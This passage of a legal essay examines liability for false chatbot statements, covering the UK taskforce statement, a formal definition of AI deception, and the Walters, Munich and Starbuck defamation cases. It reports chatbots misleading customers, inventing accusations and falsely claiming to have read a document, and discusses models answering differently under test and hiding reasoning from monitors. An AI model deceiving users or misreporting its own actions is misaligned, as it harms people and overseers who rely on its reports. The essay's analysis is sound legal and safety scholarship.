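English lawyers now have more detailed guidance on these questions, though still no leading case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the final version of its statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce had consulted on a draft earlier in the year, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes its position as largely unchanged. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that courts do not have to follow the statement. The statement itself, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately, so fraud is peripheral to it.

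The taskforce starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a company is therefore not vicariously liable for a chatbot in the way it is for an employee. Someone who wants damages for a false statement must show that a person or company made or adopted it. The taskforce expects courts to find this where a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, which would cover both Air Canada and the fund company. It thinks the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as making a statement to the customer. These are predictions because no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes.

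On negligence, the taskforce looks at the human decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than the false answer itself. Rivers skipped this step in *Moffatt*. Including it makes the test fairer to a careful company but harder for the customer, who needs to find out how the company tested its chatbot.

Deceit is harder to prove. The taskforce thinks a developer or user could commit it through a chatbot only if they intended the false output, or were reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, nobody needs to have read the particular answer, so long as humans were sufficiently involved in setting the communication's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it. This resembles the majority's view in *Quoine* that a programmer can know about a type of mistake without foreseeing each instance. A fund company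 that told its chatbot to reassure customers about losses, whatever the figures showed, could therefore be liable for a false answer that none of its staff saw.

The difficult case is a company that knows its chatbot sometimes hallucinates, or states falsehoods as fact, but doesn't know when. In *Derry*, Lord Herschell said that a false statement made without belief in its truth is fraudulent. Taken literally, this covers every false answer from an unsupervised chatbot, because no one at the company has a belief about an answer no one has read. But Herschell had in mind a speaker who asserts something without believing it, not a company with reasonable confidence in its system as a whole. The taskforce's requirement of human intention or recklessness avoids this absurd result, but leaves open how high an error rate a company can accept before its indifference to the truth becomes reckless.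 Mary Young, a lawyer whose article New Law Journal summarises, considers fraudulent intent difficult to prove when an AI system gets something wrong.

The taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to be responsible for an answer if the provider clearly says that AI generated the answer and no human reviewed it. This makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot. It makes less sense for an airline's chatbot, whose only purpose is to tell customers about the airline. If the law gave such disclaimers too much weight, companies would have an incentive to add more of them and check their chatbots' answers less.

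### Three proposals for attributing intent

The taskforce applies existing law and looks for a person or company to hold responsible. Legal scholars have considered what to do when nobody is at fault in the usual sense. Suppose the fund chatbot regularly leaves out the fall, but no manager told it to and no customer has complained.

Under Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, a court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested the chatbot on questions about recent losses. This approach fits *Moffatt*, and a customer can use it without calling an expert on machine minds. But it treats an honest oversight much like a planned deception. Damages for negligence may adequately compensate a customer who lost C$650, but they do little to deter a company that makes more from its chatbot's omissions than it will pay in compensation.

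If some AI conduct can count as intentional, as Gervais and Nay argue, a court could look for a pattern in the chatbot's answers. For example, the chatbot might give this year's figures without being asked whenever the fund has risen and omit them whenever it has fallen. A judge would infer from the same pattern in a human salesman that he was hiding losses. Drawing that inference from the chatbot's answers would let the customer use rules that require intent. Lord Bramwell would have objected that this calls a company fraudulent when nobody in it was dishonest. One answer is to limit the finding to civil remedies, since it would be much harder to justify sending a manager to prison for the chatbot's pattern of answers.

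In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that developers should build AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to refuse to break important laws even when the user asks them to. Many of those laws depend on state of mind, so they have to ask how such duties could apply to an AI agent. A court can often avoid this question by making the company pay, but a designer who wants an agent never to commit fraud has to specify what would count as fraud by the agent.

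One could replace the duty with an objective one and train the agent not to say anything a reasonable customer would misunderstand. But this would prohibit much that fraud law permits, including honest mistakes, and might make the agent so cautious that customers learn very little from it. The alternative is to define intention so that it does not depend on the agent having a human mind.

### A formal definition of deception

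Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors offered such a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). On their account, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. They define both belief and intention by how the agent behaves, or would behave in other circumstances.

An agent *believes* something if it acts as though it had observed that thing to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. If a customer asks the fund chatbot what £1,000 invested in January is worth now, and it answers £800, it is acting as though the fund has fallen 20%. If it would have given a higher figure had it observed that the fund had not fallen, it believes, in this sense, that the fund has fallen.

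To test *intention*, one imagines that the result would happen whatever the agent did, and asks whether the agent would then have lost its reason for acting as it did. Suppose the chatbot scores one point each time a customer invests. After the sentence "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year", 60% of customers invest, mostly in the belief that the fund has not fallen. After a candid answer, 20% invest. The chatbot gives the first answer. Now suppose that customers would form the same belief about the fund even after the candid answer, and would therefore invest at the same rate:

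Expected score of the misleading answer: 0.6  
Expected score of the candid answer, if customers believe the same thing anyway: 0.6

The misleading answer no longer has any advantage. The chatbot gave it because of the belief it produced, so it caused that belief intentionally. The belief is false and the chatbot doesn't share it, so the answer counts as deception even though every word of it was true.

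Suppose instead that a second chatbot earns points for brevity and none for sales. It scores 10 for the short misleading answer and 8 for the longer candid one. These scores would be the same even if customers were already going to believe that the fund had not fallen. The chatbot would still give the misleading answer because it is shorter, so the false belief is a side effect and there is no deception.

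Here the definition is narrower than the law. A human seller who knowingly reads out a misleading line because it is in the script usually has scienter. The second chatbot is in much the same position if it can predict what customers will conclude. If a court adopted the definition as its test for fraud, the chatbot's owner would escape liability where the human seller would not.

Applying the definition also requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and what else it could have done. The example stipulates the scores. With a real model, the developer knows how answers were scored during training, but the model may have learned to pursue something slightly different, such as customers' approval, which often goes with sales. Two experts could assume different goals and reach opposite conclusions from the same answers, as the experts in *ECM* got different percentages from the same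 survey replies.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the mathematical games underlying this work to agents that disagree about what game they are playing and about what the others believe. One of its examples is an AI agent undergoing an evaluation. The extension would matter for the fund chatbot too, since a customer who thinks she is talking to a neutral adviser will read its answer differently from one who knows that the chatbot earns points for sales.

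### Evidence of a model's intent

Whichever definition a court chose, someone would have to prove that it applied. In one respect, a chatbot is easier to investigate than a person, because an expert with a saved copy of the model can ask it the same question many times and change one fact at a time. Peek's lawyers could not make the tramway directors write their prospectus again under different conditions.

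She could first tell the chatbot that the fund has risen this year. If it then mentions this year's results, its earlier omission was selective. She could then remove an instruction to encourage investment. If the omissions stop, the instruction probably caused them, and whoever wrote it should explain why. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce has suggested that simulations with different inputs or safeguards could help to prove what caused a loss. The same experiments would help to show why a model answered as it did.

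The behaviour may still have an innocent explanation. The chatbot may have learned from thousands of brochures that emphasise good years, and may be imitating their style without pursuing sales. It may also answer differently when a question looks like part of a test. If the company has updated the model since the customer used it, the expert may be studying a different system.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A line such as "mentioning the fall would put the customer off" would be valuable evidence, like an internal Kraft memo. The absence of such a line would prove much less, because a model can reach an answer without writing down everything that influenced it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the reasoning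 they do write out is a weaker guide to what they are doing. An explanation the chatbot gives afterwards is weaker evidence still, because it is just another output. The same is true of any account it gives of its own design.

Researchers can also record a model's internal activity while it handles statements known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Applied to the fund chatbot, such a classifier might show that information about the fall was active in the network when the chatbot wrote its answer. That would be some evidence of knowledge, but not of purpose. A classifier trained on plain falsehoods might also fail to flag the fund sentence, because the sentence is true.

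The company controls most of this evidence, including the saved model, the standing instructions and the test results. Enyo Law advises lawyers to think early about how to preserve audit logs and testing documents. The taskforce thinks English courts could draw inferences in the customer's favour if a company failed to keep records that would have settled the matter. The records may also contain simpler evidence than a measurement of the network. For example, an email showing that a manager read that the chatbot leaves out losses and decided to launch it anyway could help prove fraud under Lord Herschell's test.

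## False statements by chatbots in court: Walters, Munich and Starbuck

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, and one lawsuit can involve all three tests. The court asks how a reader would have understood the statement, what the publisher knew or should have known, and sometimes whether anyone believed it or thought worse of the claimant because of it. Jake Moffatt sued Air Canada because its chatbot had misled him, but a defamation claimant usually knows the truth and sues over what other people may now believe.

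### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the foundation's board, wanted ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) sets out his prompts and ChatGPT's replies.

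Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl asked "can you read this" and gave the link a third time. ChatGPT answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

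Walters, a friend of Riehl's, hosts two national radio programmes on gun rights. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT nevertheless produced the full text of a complaint called *Gottlieb v. Walters*, which accused him of spending the foundation's money on himself and altering bank statements to hide it.

Riehl had the real complaint and could see that ChatGPT was describing something else. He searched for news of the accusation, found that the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, and called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who told him the whole story was made up. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint. He never published the story. The next day, he and Walters each typed the same prompts, and neither could reproduce the accusation.

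OpenAI had warned Riehl in its terms of use that ChatGPT's answers might not accurately reflect real people or facts and that he should check them. It also warned him below the text box that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons for the ruling. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to state actual facts. She also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he had no damages to recover.

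The last point was the easiest because Walters had testified that the answer did him no harm, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the case was bringing him. Courts normally presume that a false accusation of crime causes damage, but Cason held that Walters's own testimony rebutted the presumption. Walters also could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He would have had trouble even earlier in England, where, under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

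### A reasonable reader in Riehl's position

The first ground depends on how many of the circumstances particular to Riehl count as part of "Riehl's position". Anyone who typed the same prompts would also have seen the line below the text box, the reply about internet access and a later reply that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021, which was before the lawsuit was filed.

The court also considered circumstances peculiar to Riehl, which made its reasonable reader more or less Riehl himself. According to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied on the fact that he had the actual complaint. It also noted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before, and that he had established within about ninety minutes that this one was untrue.

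Cason also applied something close to an actual-effect test. She held that the answer could not be defamatory because Riehl had not believed it. Riehl was the only audience and had testified, so she did not need a survey.

A good argument for looking at the actual reader is that a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, while a newspaper has too many readers for a court to ask what each of them knew. A false accusation does little harm to a man's reputation with a friend who knows it is false.

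The judge's reasoning about how a reasonable reader would have understood the answer is less convincing. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes her as saying that a user like Riehl would not have believed the answer without trying to verify it. But people only verify what they take to be a claim of fact. Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found a different, real lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI replied in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the answer that way. That may be right, but Riehl's research suggests that he understood the accusation and doubted it.

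### What OpenAI knew

A private person who sues for defamation in Georgia has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Cason classed Walters as a public figure because he had voluntarily become a prominent voice in the gun rights debate.

Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, had objected that the relevant subject was embezzlement at the foundation, which nobody had publicly debated until ChatGPT invented a scandal. He cited the collapse of the energy company Enron, which caused a public controversy about fraud, not energy. The objection has some force, because if a court defines the debate broadly enough, a well-known campaigner loses protection against made-up stories about anything in his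 field.

The point made no difference to the result, because Cason found no evidence of negligence either. Walters had not shown what precautions a reasonable company in OpenAI's place would have taken. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing false answers, and Walters had offered no expert testimony in response.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT made things up showed that the company knew it was spreading falsehoods. He quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth. He likened OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by admitting that it might not be true. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer added at the hearing that a prudent man would not release a system that makes up random falsehoods about people. Cason answered that this would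 amount to strict liability, because any developer that ran a language model would have to pay for its mistakes, however careful the developer had been.

She was right that knowing about errors in general is different from knowing about a particular one. Every newspaper editor knows that some of next year's articles will be wrong. But a claimant in a case like this could argue more narrowly that OpenAI did not need to know anything about Walters to foresee the error, because ChatGPT could not open the link and any summary it gave was almost certain to be invented. Preventing the error would not have required anyone to check facts either. ChatGPT gave the right reply the first time, then a different one when Riehl repeated the link. Whether OpenAI could reasonably have prevented this in 2023 is a question for experts, and Walters did not call one.

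Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) proposed a similar approach in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, a brief from a New York University clinic that supported neither side. They argued that claimants should have to identify specific conduct that was unreasonably risky. They suggested borrowing from product liability law to judge how a company designed its model, and from agency law, which governs people who act through others, to judge how it supervised the model after release.

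Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set them. A company that sets the standards will seldom fall short of them, while a smaller competitor may struggle to meet them. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, is more favourable to the decision because it gives developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check a chatbot's answers before publishing them. The decision is less attractive for the person accused, who in the commentary's own example will probably lose against the developer and has better odds only against a newspaper that has repeated the story.

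### Less wary users

Suppose a charity is considering Walters as its treasurer and asks a chatbot about his background. The person asking has never met him and has no court documents. If the chatbot answers that he was once sued for embezzlement, she may move on to the next candidate, and Walters may never find out why.

Much of Cason's reasoning would not apply to this user. She believed the answer, she had no special knowledge, and her decision harmed Walters. Many newer chatbots can also search the web and open links, so she might not see replies like the ones Riehl got about ChatGPT's limits. OpenAI's best remaining argument would be the general warning.

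The company's brief cited several decisions in which cautious language had protected the defendant from liability. In one, the publication repeatedly used phrases such as "we do not know" and "we believe". Such hedges help readers because they are attached to the doubtful claims. A warning below a text box is the same for true and false answers, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt. Musser and colleagues add that a court should weigh warnings against everything else users see, including marketing that presents ChatGPT as reliable. They also point out that ChatGPT's statement that it had read the link contradicted the warning.

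Goldman observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if a general warning were always enough. A warning should probably count for more when a user asks for gossip about a stranger than when she asks a question that the company advertises its product can answer.

A Minnesota case may provide a better test. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the AI-generated summary that Google shows with its search results. The summary said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive practices. According to the complaint, there was no such lawsuit, and the sources Google cited did not mention one. Quinn Emanuel notes that the summary reached the general public instead of one well-informed journalist, and that the cited sources made it look reliable.

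Wolf River also alleges real effects, including that customers cancelled contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and claims total damages of $110 million to $210 million. A cancellation is good evidence that a customer believed something bad about the company, but Wolf River will need to show that the belief came from Google. The claimed total is also far larger than the value of the cancelled contracts, so the amount of damages is open to dispute. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

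A chatbot can also defame someone by combining facts that are true of different people. Microsoft's Bing described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Most readers would have taken "However" to introduce another fact about the educator. The court sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024, so it will probably not produce a ruling on this.

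### Two Munich publishers

A German court has considered a case involving readers with no special knowledge, though the claim was for a court order rather than damages. The claimants were a Munich publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a related company that publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the shop's name with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

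The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed the typical features of the supposed scam and advised readers how to respond. The two versions in the case accused the business of luring people into subscription traps, billing them based on phone calls that never took place, and changing its name to avoid detection. Google's AI had apparently mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

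On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, which told them to use an online form, and they did. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. Google had argued that it was only showing users what other websites said. Germany's highest civil court had protected search engines on that basis in 2018, reasoning that they cannot check every page they find and that the internet would be unusable without them.

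The Munich judges did not extend that protection to AI Overviews. The summary answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and it connected the publishers with a company that none of the linked pages had connected them with. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence how it worked. Google could also compare a summary with the linked pages without contacting anyone. People did not need AI summaries to use the internet.

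The court was also concerned that nobody would be responsible for the false connection if Google were not, which would leave the publishers unprotected. They could not sue the linked websites, because those websites had never made the connection.

### Why checking the links did not help Google

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust an AI's answer blindly, and that the links let them check it. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if listeners could find out that it is false. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers, which many people read without opening the magazine. The summary likewise made sense on its own, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages.

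This last argument would apply to ChatGPT too, but the decision does not directly contradict *Walters*. ChatGPT showed Riehl a plain warning and a reply stating that it could not read the document. Google's summary was labelled "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), and users had to click a symbol for more information about the source. The case would have been harder if Google had included a bold warning that the accusations might concern a different company, although Google would almost certainly have had to notice the mistake to write one.

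LG München I determined what a statement means by asking how an unbiased and sensible audience would understand it. Neither the speaker's intention nor the claimant's own reading counts. This is a reasonable-recipient test that gives very little weight to the individual reader, and the judges applied it without evidence that any customer had believed the summary.

The Munich judges also took a narrow view of implied claims. They refused to forbid the claim that the publishers used dubious methods to sell subscriptions and collect debts, because the summaries did not state it and readers could at most have inferred it. Under German defamation law, a court can forbid an unstated claim only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot avoid inferring. Otherwise, speakers would have to rule out every inference a reader might draw. The sentence "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year"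 would probably be allowed under this test, since a careful reader can see that it leaves the current year open. The American FTC could still object to it in an advertisement, because it needs to find only that a significant minority of consumers are misled.

### An order without fault

The publishers did not have to prove intent or negligence to get an order against Google, because German law allows a claim against anyone who causes an unlawful interference with another's rights. A court can order the interference to stop if it is likely to happen again. Google's summaries changed from one search to the next, and the disputed versions had disappeared, but the company had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that the same statements would return. For damages, the publishers would have needed to prove at least negligence.

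This approach suits AI systems because the court does not need to decide what a model or its developer meant. It is also less harsh on the company than it may seem. The judges considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after someone complains, but left this open because the publishers had complained twice. Once the order was in place, though, each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

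The lack of a human author counted against Google when the judges considered how much protection its speech deserved. They classified some of the accusations, such as the one about dubious practices, as opinions, which the German constitution protects strongly even when they are unreasonable. But they gave Google's opinion less weight because an algorithm had generated it, so it did not express any person's conviction. It also rested on a false connection with another company. In *Walters*, the lack of a human author helped the defendant on the question of fault, because nobody at OpenAI had known about the answer when ChatGPT gave it.

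The judgment is an interim order from a court of first instance. The parties only had to show that their factual claims were credible, not prove them fully, and an appeal or a full trial could lead to a different result.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, has accused Meta and Google of defaming him through their chatbots. He and Meta reached a settlement in August 2025, under which Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Two months later he sued Google in Delaware.

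Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots have invented stories about him since 2023. He complained publicly that December, when its Bard chatbot linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had failed and had handed in her resignation. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini system that month. In July and August 2025, Starbuck sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

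Starbuck's lawsuit is about 22 answers that Google's chatbots gave after those letters. The answers included claims that he had raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of this is true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether his success is possible, not whether it is probable. Google also accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a chatbot's answer can be defamatory.

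Publication means that somebody other than the claimant received the statement. Starbuck alleged that the recipients included his children, colleagues and two unnamed people who had approached him after getting answers from a Google chatbot about assault allegations or his supposed part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He also cited the chatbot's own output, which put the number of users who had received false information about him at 2,843,917. Adams accepted these allegations for now. Delaware law does not require proof that any recipient believed the accusations, so Google may be unable to benefit from a recipient's disbelief in the way OpenAI benefited from Riehl's.

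Google also relied on its warnings, but Adams declined to consider them yet. The complaint did not quote them, and the court did not know what they said, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. In *Walters*, OpenAI had established all this in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence before trial. Adams also noted that Google had cited no decision on how a warning about mistakes would affect a claim that the falsehoods were deliberate. Such a warning would probably not help much, since someone who lies deliberately can also warn people that she makes mistakes.

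Starbuck must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the answers acted with actual malice. His letters are the most promising evidence. Quinn Emanuel points out that courts normally measure fault at the time of publication, so learning of a mistake after printing a story does not show that a newspaper acted with actual malice. But each chatbot answer is a new publication, and all 22 answers came after both letters.

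Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. If they mentioned only sexual offences, they gave Google no notice that the chatbot would later invent a shooting. Still, a company that knows its system keeps inventing crimes for one named man has reason to think that the next crime it attributes to him will be invented too. In *Walters*, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. Starbuck may be able to supply such evidence for answers about himself, if the letters reached someone who could act on them.

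On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there, and that he had not described any specific harm to his reputation. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage and Starbuck had described his fear that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit.

### The chatbot's confession

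Starbuck alleged that the chatbot generated a statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google replied that he must have manipulated the chatbot into producing this statement. Google also pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the chatbot's output about its users, although the rest of his complaint described its output as constantly wrong.

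Adams would not dismiss either statement at this stage. The judge thought it possible that the chatbot could examine its own design, had found a bias against Starbuck and had reported it accurately. Adams also thought it possible that the chatbot kept track of which users received false answers. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias sensational but would not reject it before discovery, and said the court could revisit how Starbuck had obtained the admission. These two allegations might not have survived a motion to dismiss in an American federal court, where the stricter standard requires a claim to be plausible.

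Google's charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot with accurate records of its own use could still make false statements about Starbuck. But somebody has to show that this chatbot could consult such records, since its statements about itself are predicted text, like the rest of its output. Unless Google gave it access to user logs or engineering documents, or its training data included such material, it had no basis for either statement. The exactness of the figure 2,843,917 doesn't show that it is accurate, because the chatbot could have invented it, as it invented an ex-wife.

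Riehl's conversation is a useful comparison because other evidence shows what ChatGPT could do. ChatGPT first answered, correctly, that it could not read the link, but later answered that it had. Anyone who had only the second answer would have had a clear, confident and false statement from the program about its own actions.

Arguing that the chatbot's confession is legally Google's own statement would not help Starbuck much. LG München I treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement, and American courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it. But attribution only determines who is responsible for a statement. An executive's admission to a scheme is persuasive because she was in a position to know about it, and nobody has yet shown that the chatbot was in such a position.

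An expert could easily test the confession. She would put Starbuck's questions to the same version of the chatbot many times, replacing his name with those of a left-wing activist, a weather presenter and a person who does not exist. If the chatbot generated a confession to a plot against all of them, the confession about Starbuck would be worthless as evidence. If it generated confessions only about conservatives, even in response to neutral questions, that would be worth investigating, although the source might be articles in its training data accusing Google of bias. She should also see the whole original conversation, since a leading question can produce a confession.

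A chatbot's confession can help lawyers decide where to look, even when it is worthless as evidence. Google's logs should show how many people asked about Starbuck and what answers they received. Its engineering records should show whether anyone gave the model instructions about him or about conservatives in general. These documents would be much better evidence than anything the chatbot has said on those subjects.

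### The three cases compared

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Munich publishers v. Google | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding counted | A reasonable reader in the journalist's position, and the journalist himself | An unbiased and sensible audience | A recipient who would understand the accusation, even without believing it |
| Fault required | At least negligence; actual malice for a public figure | None | Actual malice, alleged but not yet proved |
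| Weight of warnings | Heavy, on both meaning and fault | Users' ability to check the links was no defence | Left until after discovery |
| Remedy sought | Damages | Order to stop | Damages |
| Outcome | Judgment for OpenAI | Interim order against Google on most claims | Google's motion to dismiss denied |

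## Consumer regulators and chatbots: Italy's DeepSeek case and the FTC's 2026 proposal

The claimants in *Walters*, *Starbuck* and the Munich case objected to particular answers. A consumer regulator can instead look at what a company tells people about its chatbot in its advertising, on its sign-up page and in the warning below the text box. Everyone sees much the same words there, so the regulator can interpret one message rather than millions of separate answers.

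### DeepSeek's English notice

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which fined Compass Banca, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025, it opened an investigation into the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, alleging that they had told users too little about hallucinations (AGCM, 2025). AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, restates the complaint as a failure to inform users in a sufficiently clear, immediate and intelligible way.

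DeepSeek displayed the warning "Generated by AI, for reference only" below the box where users typed their questions, and it added a similar line to answers about medical, legal and financial matters. Both warnings were in English, even for users in Italy who wrote in Italian. The terms of use, which covered hallucinations in more detail, were also in English.

"For reference only" is a poor warning in any language because it leaves out the risk of mistakes. A user with limited English might even take it as a recommendation, since people trust reference books.

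DeepSeek said its users already knew enough. It also argued that nobody in the industry could eliminate hallucinations, and that it was reducing them by improving its training data and letting the model consult outside sources. This second argument was largely irrelevant to AGCM's complaint, because the authority accepted that current technology cannot prevent every hallucination. AGCM wanted people to know about the risk when they decided whether, when and how to use the service.

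In effect, AGCM applied a reasonable-recipient test to something DeepSeek had left out, so the case did not depend on any one answer from the chatbot. AGCM did not cite a false statement by the chatbot or a user who had believed one, and it did not suggest that DeepSeek meant to mislead anybody. It also had hardly any marketing to examine, because the chatbot was free and DeepSeek had run no advertising campaigns in Italy.

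### The commitments of December 2025

DeepSeek offered to change its practices in September 2025 and added to the offer in November. AGCM accepted it on 16 December and made it binding with no time limit. DeepSeek promised to warn users in Italian, through a permanent notice below the text box and on the sign-up page, that AI generates the answers, which may contain inaccuracies, and that they should always check them. It would add another notice to answers on sensitive subjects and translate its terms of use. It also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more strictly, training the model on specialised questions and answers, and prioritising authoritative sources. AGCM welcomed the promise to reduce hallucinations but set no target for the reduction in its decision, and it considered the notices sufficient by themselves.

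AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. It can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million if the company breaks its commitments. This procedure gets users a better notice fairly quickly, but AGCM never decided whether the old notice had misled the average consumer.

AGCM called the new notice effective because of its language, wording, colour and type size, and because it links to the terms of use. It particularly liked the word "always". These reasons are sensible, but they reflect an official's reading of the notice, and AGCM did not cite any test of whether users notice the words or check more answers because of them. DeepSeek could have run one by showing the old notice to half of its Italian users and the new one to the rest.

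### Mistral and Nova AI

AGCM opened a similar case in June 2025 against Mistral, the French company that runs the chatbot Le Chat. According to AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply to it before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. Mistral also pointed to a help-centre page about hallucinations and said everybody knows AI systems hallucinate.

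If everybody does know, a company that omits the warning misleads no one, because a reasonable user already has the information. This is a better defence than DeepSeek's, but it assumes that people remember a general fact when it matters. Lord Bramwell thought that a tramway director could know about the Board of Trade's consent without having it in mind when he issued a prospectus. Surely someone can also know the general fact without having it in mind while reading a confidently worded answer about a medicine.

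AGCM accepted commitments from Mistral as well, so it did not rule on the point. The company agreed to warn users in Italian that Le Chat can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. In the app, where there is less room, the notice mentions only possible errors and links to the terms of service. Mistral also agreed to translate its whole website.

The third case concerned Nova AI, a service that offers several chatbots through one app. Its Turkish owner agreed to warn users about hallucinations and to make clear that the service does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. Customers might otherwise have assumed that it compares the answers and catches some of the mistakes.

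On 30 April 2026, AGCM announced the outcome of all three cases in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). It made no finding of infringement in any of them, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that AGCM imposed no fines.

AGCOM had disputed AGCM's right to handle the DeepSeek and Mistral cases. AGCOM thought the chatbots worked like search engines and came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces in Italy. In response, AGCM typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that a chatbot often composes its own reply without searching, so it is not simply a search engine. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it held Google responsible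 for its AI summaries.

### The FTC's draft of July 2026

The FTC is concerned with undisclosed design choices in chatbots, whereas AGCM was concerned with mistakes that nobody had designed them to make.

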